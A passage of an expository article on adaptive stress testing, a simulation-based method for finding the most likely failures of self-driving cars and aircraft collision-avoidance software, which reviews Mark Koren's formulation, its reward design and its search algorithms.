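# Mark Koren on adaptive stress testing: the formulation and the AST Toolbox

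## What adaptive stress testing looks for, and Koren's part in it

Adaptive stress testing (AST) is a method for checking an autonomous system, such as a self-driving car, by searching a computer simulation for the most likely way the system fails. Ritchie Lee and colleagues introduced it in 2015 to test collision-avoidance software for aircraft. Mark Koren worked on it for his doctorate at Stanford University with Mykel Kochenderfer, one of Lee's co-authors. He adapted it to self-driving cars, wrote a general formulation of it with Anthony Corso and Kochenderfer, and developed faster search methods. Engineers still use and extend AST. In *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems*, Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues (2026) used a version of it to test a ship's collision-avoidance system, with the search controlling the other ships.

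The *system under test* is the software or machine that the engineers want to check. A *disturbance* is whatever the search controls at each time step, such as a pedestrian's acceleration or the error in a sensor reading. Koren's papers call it an "environment action". A *rollout* is one simulated run, and its *initial condition* is the set of positions and speeds at the start. The *failure set*, written $E$, is the set of simulator states that count as the event the search is looking for, usually a collision.

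### Why rare failures escape ordinary tests

Good systems are hard to test because they rarely fail. In his doctoral thesis, *Approximate methods for validating autonomous systems in simulation*, Koren (2021) mentions experts who think self-driving cars will not be safe enough until they crash only once in a billion miles. A thousand cars driving at 50 miles an hour, day and night, would need more than two years to cover that distance. A fleet that just met the standard would crash once on average in that time, and engineers could learn very little about the crash rate from one crash. In principle, they would also have to start the count again for each new version of the software.

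Simulation removes the danger and much of the cost. A simulator is a program that moves a model of the world forward in small time steps, working out at each one where the car and everything around it will be next. The obvious way to use it is Monte Carlo sampling: draw the disturbances at random, as often as they occur in life, run the scenario many times and count the failures. If the true failure probability is $P$ and the engineer runs $N$ rollouts, the typical relative error of the estimate is

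$$\sqrt{\frac{1-P}{N P}}.$$

Kruse, Schlichting and Kochenderfer (2025) start from this formula in *Scalable Importance Sampling in High Dimensions with Low-Rank Mixture Proposals* because it shows why a small $P$ is hard to estimate. Estimating a one-in-a-million chance of failure with an error of about 10% takes 100 million rollouts.

A commercial product gives a feel for this. Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, ran 2,000 Monte Carlo rollouts of a self-driving truck's planning software while another vehicle cut in ahead of it. That took 26 hours and produced no collision. By the usual statistics, 2,000 clean runs rule out only failure rates above roughly 0.15%, and only for that one scenario. AST, after 1,000 rollouts of training, caused collisions in 94.6% of 300 further rollouts. (That percentage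 measures how well the trained search works. It is no guide to how often the truck would crash on a road.)

Trying every possibility is hopeless too, because there are too many. In *Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing*, Koren and Kochenderfer (2019) use the example of a car approaching a crosswalk while one pedestrian crosses. The disturbance has six components, two for the pedestrian's acceleration and four for sensor noise, and a rollout lasts up to 50 steps. If each component can take just three values, there are $3^{300}$ possible rollouts, or about $10^{143}$. One could shrink the problem by making the pedestrian walk in a straight line at various speeds. Koren and Kochenderfer reject this because real pedestrians do not always walk straight, some paths may lead into a sensor's blind spot, and a fleet drives so many miles that even unlikely collisions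 matter. Formal verification, which tries to prove mathematically that no failure exists, also has to consider every possible execution. Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020), including Koren, point out in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* that it often cannot handle large systems.

### A search that learns

AST searches for failures deliberately, using reinforcement learning, a family of methods in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward and gradually shifts towards the actions that lead to higher rewards. The usual framework is the Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of states, actions, a rule for how likely each next state is, and a reward for each step. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones. A solution to an MDP is a policy, which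 is a rule that picks an action in every state to maximize the total reward over the whole run.

In most robotics the learner is the robot. In AST the driving software stays fixed and the learner controls what surrounds it. Its task is to solve

$$\max_{a_0,\dots,a_{t-1}} \; \prod_{i=0}^{t-1} p(a_i \mid s_i) \quad \text{subject to} \quad s_t \in E,$$

where $s_i$ is the state at step $i$, $a_i$ is the disturbance chosen there, and $p$ is a model of how likely that disturbance is in ordinary life. In words: of all the sequences of disturbances that end in a failure, find the likeliest. A reward that penalises unlikely disturbances, and penalises a rollout without a failure far more heavily, turns this into something a learner can optimise.

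Adaptive stress testing looks for the most likely failure because some failure can nearly always be found. For example, an oncoming car can swerve into the lane too late for any driving software to avoid a crash. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018) use this example in *Adaptive Stress Testing* to explain why a search for any failure tends to return useless ones, and Koren makes the same argument in his thesis.

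### From aircraft to cars

Lee, Kochenderfer and colleagues presented the method in *Adaptive Stress Testing of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems* (2015), at an avionics conference in Prague. They tested a prototype of ACAS X, software then in development for the US Federal Aviation Administration that warns pilots of nearby aircraft and tells them to climb or descend. They searched for likely near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The search did not need access to the software's internal state, which mattered because the agency supplied ACAS X as a compiled program.

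Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues report in their longer account that the search found a near collision in 18 of 100 simulated encounters between two aircraft and in 25 of 100 encounters among three. Monte Carlo sampling, given the same computing time on two-aircraft encounters, found none. In some of the two-aircraft cases, the planes crossed in altitude during the five seconds that the simulated pilot takes to respond, so a plane that had been told to climb began its climb from below the other one. The three-aircraft cases exposed something closer to a design flaw. ACAS X decides pair by pair which plane goes up and which goes down, and in rare geometries all three planes receive contradictory messages and end up with the same instruction. The developers already knew of this problem and were working on it, so the result is better evidence that AST finds real weaknesses than that it finds new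 ones.

Koren, Alsaif and colleagues presented Koren's first paper on the subject, *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles*, at a symposium on intelligent vehicles in 2018; the version in circulation is from 2019. They replaced the aircraft with a car at a crosswalk and let the search control both the pedestrians and the noise in the car's sensors. They also offered deep reinforcement learning, which trains a neural network to choose the disturbances, as an alternative to the tree search Lee had used.

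*The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer, 2020), presented at a robotics workshop in 2019, came next. It states the method in general terms, without tying it to a particular vehicle, and describes three different problems in one notation: a pole balanced on a cart, the crosswalk, and ACAS X. In October 2019, Koren and Kochenderfer presented their efficiency paper in Auckland. Its main advance was a single trained network that covers a range of initial conditions, where earlier work needed a separate search for each. Koren's 2021 thesis collects this work and adds further search techniques, a way of using fast, less accurate simulators to save time on slower, more accurate ones, and the AST Toolbox, an open-source Python package.

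### Two reasons, and two warnings

The formulation paper gives two reasons for looking for the most likely failure. Finding that failure puts an upper bound on the likelihood of any other, since "all other failures are at most as-likely". It also shows designers what might go wrong so that they can fix it.

The practical reason does not apply to every failure the search finds. In the first car paper, Koren and colleagues ran three versions of the crosswalk scenario. In two of them, the search made a pedestrian walk into the car, and they conceded that these collisions gave the car's designer nothing to change. In the other, the car was at fault because its driving model ignored anyone who had not yet stepped into the road. The remedy was to make the model account for people beyond the kerb. Koren and colleagues had knowingly used an unsafe driving model, so this was a demonstration of the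 method rather than a discovery. They proposed narrowing $E$ to collisions for which the car is responsible, but left the formal definition of blame this requires for later work.

Koren and colleagues also warn in the formulation paper that AST "is not a silver bullet". It needs accurate models of all the actors in a scenario. It can settle on a local optimum, a failure that is more likely than similar failures but less likely than a very different one that it missed.

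A "most likely" failure is the most likely only under the assumptions built into the simulation. In some of the near collisions found in the ACAS X work, one aircraft suddenly accelerated vertically towards the other as they were about to pass. Lee and colleagues judged these cases even rarer than their model implied, because the simulator left out the traffic alerts that real pilots would already have received. In the crosswalk paper, the simulated pedestrian on average holds course, whatever the car is doing.

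The best evidence on local optima comes from the truck study. Warner and colleagues found that AST's collisions all followed a similar pattern. They compared AST with a method that trains a diffusion model, a type of generative neural network, to produce many different failures. The average log-likelihood was about −2,870 for AST's collisions and −1,491 for the diffusion model's (values closer to zero are more likely). AST also added sensor error in a direction that the collision did not require. These figures are averages, and better settings might narrow the gap, since the team had limited computing time for tuning. Still, the results give reason to doubt that AST found the most likely collision.

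### How far the bound reaches

The likelihood of the most likely failure path, $p^*$, is an upper bound on the likelihood of any single failure path. AST reports the likelihood of the best path it *found*, which equals $p^*$ only if the search reached the true maximum. Lee's tree search converges to the optimum as the number of iterations grows without limit, but no actual test runs that long. If the search stops short of the maximum, the reported likelihood is too low, which makes the system look safer than it is. If the search finds no failure, there is no bound to report. Lee and colleagues say that in the encounters where they found no near collision, either none was reachable or the search missed it.

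Suppose the search does succeed. The bound then covers each failure path singly, and says nothing about their sum. Take a system with one failure path of probability 0.000001 and 10,000 others of probability 0.0000005 each. AST correctly returns the first, and every other path respects the bound. The total chance of failure is

$$0.000001 + 10{,}000 \times 0.0000005 = 0.005001,$$

about 5,000 times the probability of the most likely path. An engineer who repaired only that path would remove 0.02% of the risk, unless the same flaw lay behind many of the others. What $p^*$ does give in a case like this is a floor, since the total cannot be smaller than its largest part. A ceiling would require knowing how many failure paths there are, and AST does not count them.

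In most simulators, disturbances vary continuously, so any exact path has probability zero and AST maximises a probability density instead. Lee and colleagues report a density of $5.3 \times 10^{-18}$ for one of their near collisions and describe it as an unnormalised measure of likelihood. Such densities can help to rank paths, but they are not probabilities. The total probability of failure is an integral of the density over the whole failure region, and a wide region of low density can contribute more to it than a sharp peak.

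So Koren's first reason is true in a narrower sense than the phrase "a bound on the likelihood of failures" might suggest. In a later survey, Corso, Koren and colleagues define finding the most likely failure and estimating the total probability of failure as separate problems, and they link the estimate to acceptance and certification. For ACAS X, estimates of that kind came from other studies. One of them, covering nearly six million simulated encounters, put the probability of a near mid-air collision at 1.7 in 10,000 with ACAS X, compared with 2.2 in 10,000 with the older system it was to replace.

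Running millions of rollouts is not always practical. In 2025, Kruse and colleagues published a method that estimates the total probability of failure with fewer, using a form of importance sampling. It draws disturbances $x$ from a distribution $q$ that favours failures, rather than from their natural distribution $p$, and corrects for the bias by giving each failure the weight $p(x)/q(x)$. The estimate is the average of these weights over all rollouts, with safe rollouts counting as zero. Their contribution is a form of $q$ that stays manageable when there are many disturbances; one test, of a fighter jet's ground-collision avoidance, had 202. On each of five test problems, a variant using the new form came closest to a Monte Carlo reference value. If $q$ hardly ever samples an important kind of failure, however, that kind will usually be missing from the estimate, and the system will again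 look safer than it is.

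## Writing the test down: simulator, disturbances and reward

To test a particular system with AST, an engineer has to supply a simulator that contains it, a failure set $E$ and a reward. The goal is still the likeliest sequence of disturbances that ends in $E$. In the formulation paper, Koren and colleagues treat the simulator as a function $f$, with

$$s_t = f(a_t, s_{t-1}).$$

Given the previous state and a disturbance, the simulator returns exactly one next state. All the uncertainty therefore lies in the disturbances, and the probability of a trajectory is the probability of its sequence of disturbances. Lee and colleagues assume that disturbances at different steps are independent, so this probability is the product of the per-step probabilities.

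That assumption is convenient but unrealistic, because someone who starts to veer usually keeps veering. With steps of a tenth of a second, the model treats a one-second swerve as ten independent unlikely events, which can make it seem far rarer than it is.

### What the simulator has to provide

The *solver* is the algorithm that chooses the disturbances and learns from the reward. It needs only three functions from the simulator $S$:

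- INITIALIZE($S, s_0$) resets the simulator to the starting state $s_0$.
- STEP($S, E, a$) applies the disturbance $a$ and moves time forward by one step. It returns the probability of that transition and whether the new state is in $E$.
- ISTERMINAL($S, E$) returns true if the current state is in $E$ or the rollout has reached the horizon $T$, the step at which a run without a failure stops.

None of these gives the solver access to the simulator's internal state, so AST can treat the simulator as a black box. But the best disturbance depends on where the car and the pedestrian are, so the solver needs a substitute for the state, and it can use the list of disturbances so far. From a fixed start, the same list always leads to the same state if the disturbances account for every random event in the simulation. To return to an earlier state, the solver resets the simulator and replays the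 disturbances that led to that state.

Koren and Kochenderfer state that the solver must control all the randomness and that the system under test must be deterministic. If the driving software drew its own random numbers, the same disturbances could cause a crash on one run but not on the next, and an engineer who replayed a reported failure might not see it again.

### The crosswalk test

In Koren's standard example, a car travelling at 25 miles an hour (11.2 m/s) is about 35 metres from a crosswalk, and a pedestrian is about to cross. The system under test is based on the Intelligent Driver Model, a formula that sets a car's acceleration from its speed and the gap to the vehicle ahead. Koren and colleagues modified it to treat the nearest pedestrian in the road as the vehicle ahead. If nobody is in the road, the car holds its speed.

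At each step the solver sets the six components of the disturbance for each pedestrian:

$$a = [a_x,\; a_y,\; \epsilon_{v_x},\; \epsilon_{v_y},\; \epsilon_x,\; \epsilon_y].$$

The first two are the pedestrian's acceleration along the road and across it. The other four are errors in the car's measurements of the pedestrian's velocity and position. The simulator moves the pedestrian, then adds the errors to the true values to produce a sensor reading. A tracker smooths the reading by predicting the pedestrian's position and correcting it by 85% of the gap between prediction and measurement. The driving model receives only this smoothed estimate and uses it to brake or accelerate. Because the solver controls both the pedestrian's movement and the errors, it can search for collisions caused by odd pedestrian behaviour, bad sensing, or both.

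According to the documentation page for the AST Toolbox's *ast_toolbox.simulators.example_av_simulator package*, a step lasts 0.1 seconds, so a 50-step rollout covers five seconds. A collision means the pedestrian is within 2.5 metres of the car's position along the road and within 1.4 metres across it.

The likelihood of a disturbance comes from a Gaussian (bell-curve) model with a mean of zero, which corresponds to a pedestrian walking straight on at a steady speed and a car with perfect sensors. The variance is 0.1 for acceleration along the road, 0.01 for acceleration across it and 0.1 for each sensor error. Measured in standard deviations, an acceleration across the road is about three times as unusual as the same acceleration along it, so the search is penalised less for turning a pedestrian towards the car than for hurrying them over the road. Koren and colleagues chose the acceleration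 values to get pedestrians across the street with some sideways movement, and left a more realistic model for later.

Other systems need different disturbances. The term covers anything random that affects the environment, so, as Sitorus and colleagues note, each test has to specify its disturbances. In the formulation paper's simplest example, a neural network pushes a cart left and right to keep a pole upright. The disturbance is a single number, an extra force on the cart, and the failure set contains the states in which the pole has tilted too far or the cart has moved too far from its starting point. The ACAS X simulator, at the other extreme, combines models of sensors, aircraft and pilots. Controlling these one by one would be laborious, so the solver chooses seeds for the random number generators. A seed is a number that fixes everything a generator will produce, so the same seed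 always gives the same gust or pilot's delay, although the solver never sets either directly.

### The reward and its signs

The general reward in the formulation paper has three cases:

| Situation | Reward |
|---|---|
| The rollout has reached a failure | $0$ |
| Time has run out without a failure | $-\alpha - \beta f(s)$ |
| Any other step | $-g(a) - \eta h(s)$ |

Zero is meant to be the best possible reward. When time runs out, $\alpha$ is a large fixed penalty and $\beta f(s)$ is an optional extra term (this $f$ is not the simulator function above). In the crosswalk test, the extra term is a *distance heuristic* that makes the penalty larger the further the pedestrian is from the car at the end. On all other steps, $g(a)$ accounts for how unusual the disturbance is, and $\eta h(s)$ is an optional hint, which none of the paper's three examples uses.

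Without the distance heuristic, all misses carry the same fixed penalty. Koren and Kochenderfer (2020) point out in *Adaptive Stress Testing without Domain Heuristics using Go-Explore* that the preference for likely disturbances can then lead the solver away from failures altogether. But the heuristic also introduces a bias, because it uses the distance at the end of the rollout rather than at the closest approach. A car that misses a pedestrian by half a metre at step 30 and drives on at full speed is about 22 metres away by step 50. That rollout scores far worse than one in which the car has stopped three metres short of a pedestrian and is waiting. Early in training, the reward therefore favours stopped cars with people near them over near misses.

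The signs in the printed formula are also inconsistent. The paper recommends making $g(a)$ proportional to $\log P(a)$, but the formula subtracts $g(a)$. A disturbance with probability 0.5 would add $-\log 0.5 \approx 0.7$ to the reward, and one with probability 0.001 would add 6.9, so the solver would favor the rarer one. For the crosswalk, the paper gives $\alpha$ and $\beta$ as −100,000 and −10,000, which turn the formula's penalty for a miss into a large bonus. Koren and Kochenderfer's efficiency paper prints the same negative values.

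The accompanying text makes the intention clear, and the AST Toolbox's *Source code for ast_toolbox.rewards.example_av_reward* uses the correct signs. It gives a reward of 0 for a crash, −100,000 − 10,000 × distance for a miss, and minus the *Mahalanobis distance* $M$ for any other step. The formula works if $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are positive and $g$ is a cost that grows as disturbances become less likely. The car papers subtract a distance, whereas Lee and colleagues add a log-likelihood.

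The Mahalanobis distance measures how far a disturbance is from the average one, in units of its normal spread. With a mean of zero and covariance matrix $\Sigma$,

$$M(a) = \sqrt{a^{\top} \Sigma^{-1} a}.$$

When the components are independent, as here, this means dividing each one by its standard deviation, squaring the results, adding them and taking the square root of the sum. An acceleration of about 1.6 m/s² along the road, with everything else at zero, has size 5. Disturbances drawn at random from the model have an average size of about 2.35, because each combines six small deviations.

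### Three rollouts, two scales

Koren's 2018 car paper and the 2019 efficiency paper use different rewards for the same crosswalk. The earlier one charges $\log(1+M)$ per step and $10{,}000 + 1{,}000 \times$ distance for a miss. The later one charges $M$ per step and $100{,}000 + 10{,}000 \times$ distance. Three invented rollouts with a 50-step horizon show the effect:

| Rollout | 2019 reward | 2018 reward |
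|---|---|---|
| Crash at step 20, after 19 disturbances of size 5 | −95 | −34 |
| Crash at step 20, after 19 disturbances of size 3 | −57 | −26 |
| No crash, 2 m apart at the end, after 49 disturbances of size 1 | −120,049 | −12,034 |

Both rewards rank the rollouts as intended, with any crash scoring higher than any miss and the crash with smaller disturbances scoring higher than the other. The penalty for a miss is much larger than this ranking requires. The AST Toolbox tutorial keeps each sensor error within ±3 for a single pedestrian, so the errors alone can lower the reward by at most about 930 over 49 steps.

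Scores are not comparable between the papers. If a crash scores −57 after 19 equal disturbances, each disturbance has size 3 under the 2019 reward and about 19 under the 2018 reward. The tutorial's text describes the logarithmic version, but its code uses plain $M$.

### Where reward and likelihood part

Neither version quite measures likelihood. Under a Gaussian model, the log-likelihood of a disturbance is a constant minus $M^2/2$, so the square of the distance is what counts. Compare two pairs of disturbances, one with sizes 2 and 2, the other with sizes 0 and 3.5. The 2019 reward charges 4 for the first pair and 3.5 for the second, and so prefers the second. The squares add up to 8 and 12.25, which makes the second pair less likely by a factor of

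$$e^{(12.25-8)/2} \approx 8.$$

The logarithm in the 2018 reward makes this worse. It penalises disturbances of sizes 0 and 7 less than two of size 2, although the first pair is about 800 million times less likely under the Gaussian model. Both rewards favour a few violent jolts over many mild ones, so the best-scoring crash may not be the most likely one. A penalty of $M^2/2$ would remove the mismatch. Without that change, an engineer can still save every crash the solver finds and rank them afterwards by the sum of squares, but this can't recover crashes that the search missed.

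A smaller discrepancy is that the reward on the step where the crash happens is zero whatever the disturbance was, so the last disturbance is not penalized. This hardly matters at the crosswalk, because an acceleration of 1 m/s² for a tenth of a second moves a pedestrian by a centimetre at most. It could matter in a simulator with long time steps, where a single disturbance can cause the failure. Lee and colleagues' formula avoids the problem by adding the reward for a failure to the log-likelihoods of all the disturbances.

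The other discrepancy is the discount factor, which shrinks rewards more the later they come. Koren's deep reinforcement learning solvers use 0.99, so in training the penalty for a disturbance at step 50 is only 61% of what it would be at step 1. Lee and colleagues set the factor to 1 so that the total reward would reflect the likelihood of the path.

### Which collisions count

A reward with correct signs and scaling can still produce useless results if $E$ is too broad, as it was in the two crosswalk scenarios where the pedestrian was to blame. Blame depended largely on where the pedestrian started. A lone pedestrian who started two metres from the centre of the car's lane had to turn towards the car to be hit, whereas one who started four metres away only had to keep walking, and the car reacted too late.

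In *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (2019), Corso, Du and colleagues addressed the problem of blame that Koren and colleagues had left open. They used Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of driving rules that defines safe distances and the proper response when a gap becomes too small. With their settings, a car travelling at 25 miles an hour needs about nine metres to stop for a pedestrian ahead. Once a pedestrian is too close both along the road and across it, the car must respond as the rules require, and any step on which it fails to do so counts as improper.

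They then narrowed the failure set to collisions in which the share of improper steps, $f_{\text{imp}}$, exceeded a threshold. The same share replaced the distance heuristic, on the assumption that rollouts with more improper driving are closer to a collision. (The printed formula subtracts it, which would penalise the very rollouts they wanted, so this sign looks reversed too.)

To test the change, they trained one solver with the ordinary reward and one with the RSS version, and drew 1,000 sequences of disturbances from each. With the ordinary reward, the most common collisions were not the car's fault. In one, the pedestrian walked into the side of a car that had slowed down and was driving past. With the RSS reward, every recorded collision involved some improper driving, and in most of them the car drove improperly for more than a quarter of the steps. Engineers can work on failures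 like one in which sensor noise kept the car from stopping for a pedestrian who had walked out in front of it.

Their second change, meant to reduce repetition, replaced the zero reward for a crash with a bonus that grew with the crash's average distance from the failure paths already found. They tried this with two cars and two pedestrians, and counted an approach to within half a metre as a failure. The ordinary reward produced 25 failures, all of the same kind: a pedestrian moving too close to a car that had stopped. With the bonus and the same number of iterations, the pedestrian still caused 15 of the 25 failures, but in four the lead car braked too little for a pedestrian, and in six the second car came too close to the first.

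The distance heuristic may explain why the search kept focusing on stopped cars under the ordinary reward, although Corso and colleagues did not test this. Their bonus lets a strange crash outscore a more likely one, so the top result is no longer meant to be the most likely failure. They left combining the two changes for later work.

Deciding who is at fault remains an active problem. In *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles*, Xiao, Yan and colleagues (2026) train a simulated road user to cause collisions that a careful and competent driver would have avoided, a standard they take from a United Nations regulation. On recorded city traffic, 88.7% of their collisions met this standard, about twice the share for the best outside method they compared. They also judged the same collisions by two other models of good driving, and the car was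 at fault in 79.7% under a Japanese model and 97.1% under RSS. Because RSS was the strictest of the three, the 2019 results should be read with some caution. A more lenient standard might have cleared the car in some of the collisions that Corso and colleagues counted against it.

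## Choosing a solver: tree search or deep reinforcement learning

Once the simulator, the failure set and the reward exist, the engineer has to choose a solver. In the formulation paper, Koren and colleagues leave the choice open and name two candidates: Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), which Lee had used on aircraft, and deep reinforcement learning (deep RL). Both can use the same reward, but they search very differently, and each can miss collisions that the other finds.

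### How tree search picks disturbances

MCTS builds a tree whose root is the start of the simulation. Each branch is a disturbance the solver has tried, and each node represents the sequence of disturbances leading to it. In Lee and colleagues' version for AST, the solver picks random seeds, which the simulator turns into disturbances.

Every iteration starts at the root and works down. At each node the solver either tries a new seed or follows an old one. Among the old ones, it follows the branch with the highest value of

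$$Q(s,a) + c\sqrt{\frac{\log N(s)}{N(s,a)}}.$$

Here $Q(s,a)$ is the average total reward from that branch onwards, $N(s)$ is the number of visits to the node, $N(s,a)$ is how many times the solver has taken the branch, and $c$ is a constant. The second term is an exploration bonus for branches with few visits. With $c = 100$, the value Lee and colleagues used, and 100 visits to the node, a branch with four visits gets a bonus of about 107 and one with 50 visits gets about 30. The solver therefore chooses the first unless its average reward is at least 77 points lower. When the solver reaches a node that is not yet in the tree, it adds the node, finishes the run with random seeds and uses the total reward to update the averages along the path.

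There are so many possible seeds that a solver could try a new one every time, but it would then never return to a branch, and each average would come from a single run. *Progressive widening* prevents this by allowing a new seed only while the node has fewer than $kN(s)^{\alpha}$ branches. With Lee's settings ($k = 0.5$, $\alpha = 0.85$), a node with 1,000 visits can have about 177 branches. Lowering $\alpha$ to 0.5, which Koren used later, reduces this to 16. Koren's papers call their variant *double* progressive widening because it also limits how many next states the tree records for each action. The second limit has no effect in AST because each seed leads to exactly one next state.

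Seeds make the method easy to attach to almost any simulator, but they give the solver only coarse control over the disturbances. Neighboring seeds, such as 41 and 42, produce unrelated disturbances, so the solver can't slightly adjust a promising one and can only draw another. One seed also determines all the disturbances in a time step, so the solver can't keep a useful swerve and drop the pointless sensor error that came with it.

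### How deep reinforcement learning picks them

Deep RL replaces the tree with a neural network. In the first car paper, Koren and colleagues gave the network the current state and had it output the mean of a Gaussian distribution, from which the solver drew the next disturbance. The spread of the distribution was learned separately. (This Gaussian describes what the solver is currently trying. The Gaussian in the reward, which never changes, describes how likely each disturbance is in ordinary life.)

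After a batch of rollouts, the solver estimates the *advantage* of each disturbance, which is how much more reward it led to than the network's usual behaviour would have from the same state. It then adjusts the network's weights to make high-advantage disturbances more probable. Koren and colleagues used trust region policy optimization (TRPO), which limits how much the output distribution can change in one update. Koren and his co-authors used a related algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), for the experiments with Go-Explore and detailed simulators described below.

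Because the network outputs ordinary numbers, training can adjust each one gradually. For example, it can reduce a sensor error towards zero without changing the pedestrian's acceleration.

### The 2018 comparison

Koren and colleagues ran both solvers on their three crosswalk scenarios and counted calls to the simulator's STEP function, which took up most of the computing time.

| Scenario | MCTS calls | Deep RL calls | MCTS reward | MCTS reward without sensor noise | Deep RL reward |
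|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: one pedestrian, 2 m from lane centre | 491 million | 0.8 million | −131 | −71 | −62 |
| 2: one pedestrian, 4 m from lane centre | 1.85 million | 0.8 million | −38 | −15 | −1.7 |
| 3: two pedestrians | 1.61 billion | 1 million | −161 | −104 | −52 |

They concluded that deep RL needs less than 1% of the calls that MCTS needs. By their own figures, it needed 0.16% as many in scenario 1 and 0.06% in scenario 3, but 43% in scenario 2.

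The MCTS counts are also unusual because each is the average over 100 runs multiplied by 100. Koren and colleagues justify this as the number of calls needed for confidence in the result. An average single run took 4.91 million calls in scenario 1, 18,500 in scenario 2 and 16.1 million in scenario 3. Compared with those averages, deep RL used 16% as many calls in scenario 1 and 6% as many in scenario 3, but 43 times as many in scenario 2.

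Even these ratios compare different stopping points, because the MCTS count ends at the first collision in any rollout, while the deep RL count runs until training converges. In scenarios 1 and 3, deep RL converged before an average tree search found its first collision, so its advantage there looks real. In scenario 2, the pedestrian only has to keep walking to be hit, and an average tree search found a collision after the equivalent of about 185 rollouts of 100 steps.

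The rewards are better evidence for deep RL, which scored higher in all three scenarios. Much of the gap comes from sensor noise that the collision did not need. Without that noise, the gap shrinks from 69 points to 9 in scenario 1. In scenario 3 it only halves, partly because one seed controls both pedestrians in the tree search. The tree search made the pedestrian who was never hit accelerate hard across the road, while deep RL barely disturbed that pedestrian's walk.

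Under the 2018 reward, an average random disturbance lowers the score by about 1.2, so the tree search's −38 in scenario 2 is equivalent to about 31 steps of ordinary variation and does not indicate a rare event. Most likely both solvers found the same collision, and deep RL removed nearly all the noise from it.

### One network for many starting positions

Deep RL also had more information. Its network received each pedestrian's position and velocity relative to the car from the simulator, whereas MCTS used only its own list of seeds. In the efficiency paper, Koren and Kochenderfer treat deep RL's reliance on the simulator's internal state as a flaw, because exposing the internal variables of a large simulator can be difficult, and a simulator from another company may not allow it.

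The other flaw was that each network worked for only one initial condition. A car that starts 30 metres from the crosswalk may fail differently from one that starts 40 metres away. The crosswalk scenario has five starting quantities: two for the pedestrian's position, one for the car's, and a speed for each. Splitting each quantity's range into two parts gives 32 combinations, each of which needs its own network. Three parts give 243 combinations, and ten give 100,000.

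Koren and Kochenderfer replaced the network with a recurrent one, which carries a set of numbers called the hidden state from each step to the next. They used long short-term memory (LSTM) layers, a design that can retain information over many steps. At each step the network's input is

$$x_t = [a_{t-1},\, s_0],$$

the previous disturbance and the initial condition. The hidden state accumulates these inputs over the run, so it can stand in for the simulator's own state, as the list of seeds does in tree search. Each training rollout starts from a random point in the ranges, with the car 26 to 44 metres away, for example, and the pedestrian walking at up to 2 m/s. One network therefore learns to handle all of them.

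For the test they divided the ranges into 32 bins. They ran MCTS, the old network and a recurrent network without the $s_0$ input separately for each bin, starting from its centre. They trained the generalising network once, on the whole range. They then evaluated it at the bin centres, and also by sampling starts within each bin and keeping the best result.

| Solver | Bins with a collision | Best reward | Average reward of collisions |
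|---|---|---|---|
| MCTS | 21 | −145.80 | −192.92 |
| Old network, one per bin | 29 | −139.38 | −229.80 |
| Recurrent network, one per bin | 30 | −125.51 | −236.25 |
| Generalising network, bin centres | 25 | −98.85 | −148.48 |
| Generalising network, best sample per bin | 32 | −91.67 | −133.86 |

The first four rows are directly comparable because they use the same 32 starting points. The 32 out of 32 in the last row is not comparable with them, because there the network had several starts to choose from in every bin. At the bin centres, the generalising network found the best collision of any solver but succeeded in five fewer bins than the separately trained recurrent networks, a disadvantage for an engineer who needs an answer for each particular start. The averages are hard to compare even within the first four rows, because they cover only the bins where each solver succeeded. MCTS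 may have a good average because it failed in the difficult bins.

The cleanest result comes from comparing the second and third rows. The recurrent network had no access to the simulator's state but found collisions in as many bins as the network that had access.

During training, the generalising network's best failure scored −100.99, against −114.19 for the separate recurrent networks. It settled after about 100 iterations, while the others were still improving after 500. But those 500 iterations were split among 32 networks, about 16 each. The generalising network's best failure could also come from anywhere in the ranges instead of from 32 fixed points, so part of the 13-point gap may reflect better starting positions. The number of simulator steps used is unclear, because the paper gives the batch size both as 500,000 steps and as 1,000 rollouts of at most 50 steps, which is at most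 50,000.

### Searching without a distance heuristic

All these experiments used the distance heuristic. For tests without such a heuristic, Koren and Kochenderfer used Go-Explore, an algorithm that had set records on the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, in which a player must complete several tasks before scoring.

Go-Explore keeps a pool of *cells*, each of which records a point the search has reached and the disturbances that led there. To start a rollout, it picks a cell, replays those disturbances and continues at random. It favours cells with a high estimated value and few visits, so it does not have to rediscover a promising opening each time. The original algorithm identifies a cell by a compressed version of the game's state. To keep the simulator a black box, Koren and Kochenderfer instead used the step number and a rounded version of the latest disturbance. As a result, two rollouts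 can share a cell even though the pedestrian is in front of the car in one and still on the pavement in the other.

They compared Go-Explore with MCTS and a recurrent deep RL solver in three versions of the crosswalk, allowing each solver 100 iterations with a batch size of 500:

- In the easy version the distance heuristic was on, and a pedestrian who kept walking would be hit. All three solvers found failures. Deep RL's was the most likely and Go-Explore's the least.
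- In the medium version the heuristic was off and the pedestrian started two metres further back, so a collision required unusual disturbances. Deep RL found nothing. MCTS and Go-Explore both found failures, and those from MCTS were more likely.
- The hard version was the same five seconds cut into 100 steps instead of 50. Only Go-Explore found a failure.

Koren and Kochenderfer attribute the last result to the longer sequence. Shorter steps also make random accelerations cancel out more. If the accelerations keep the same range, halving the step reduces the resulting spread in the pedestrian's speed by about 30%, which makes a chance collision even less likely. The budget was small, so deep RL or MCTS might have succeeded with more time.

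Go-Explore's second phase, the *backward algorithm*, takes a known failure and trains a deep RL network on it. The first rollouts start just before the crash, where a collision is easy to cause and the network mainly has to make it more likely. The starting point then moves back a step at a time until it reaches the beginning, which breaks one long search into a series of short ones.

The backward algorithm improved every failure that the three solvers had found. In the easy version, where the best possible reward is 0, the failures from MCTS and deep RL ended up with rewards very close to 0. Some of the gain may come from extra simulation, because the backward algorithm ran for another 100 iterations with batches ten times as large. That matters most for deep RL, which was still improving when its run ended. MCTS and Go-Explore had hardly improved after their first failure, so running them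 longer would probably have helped them less.

### From a cheap simulator to a detailed one

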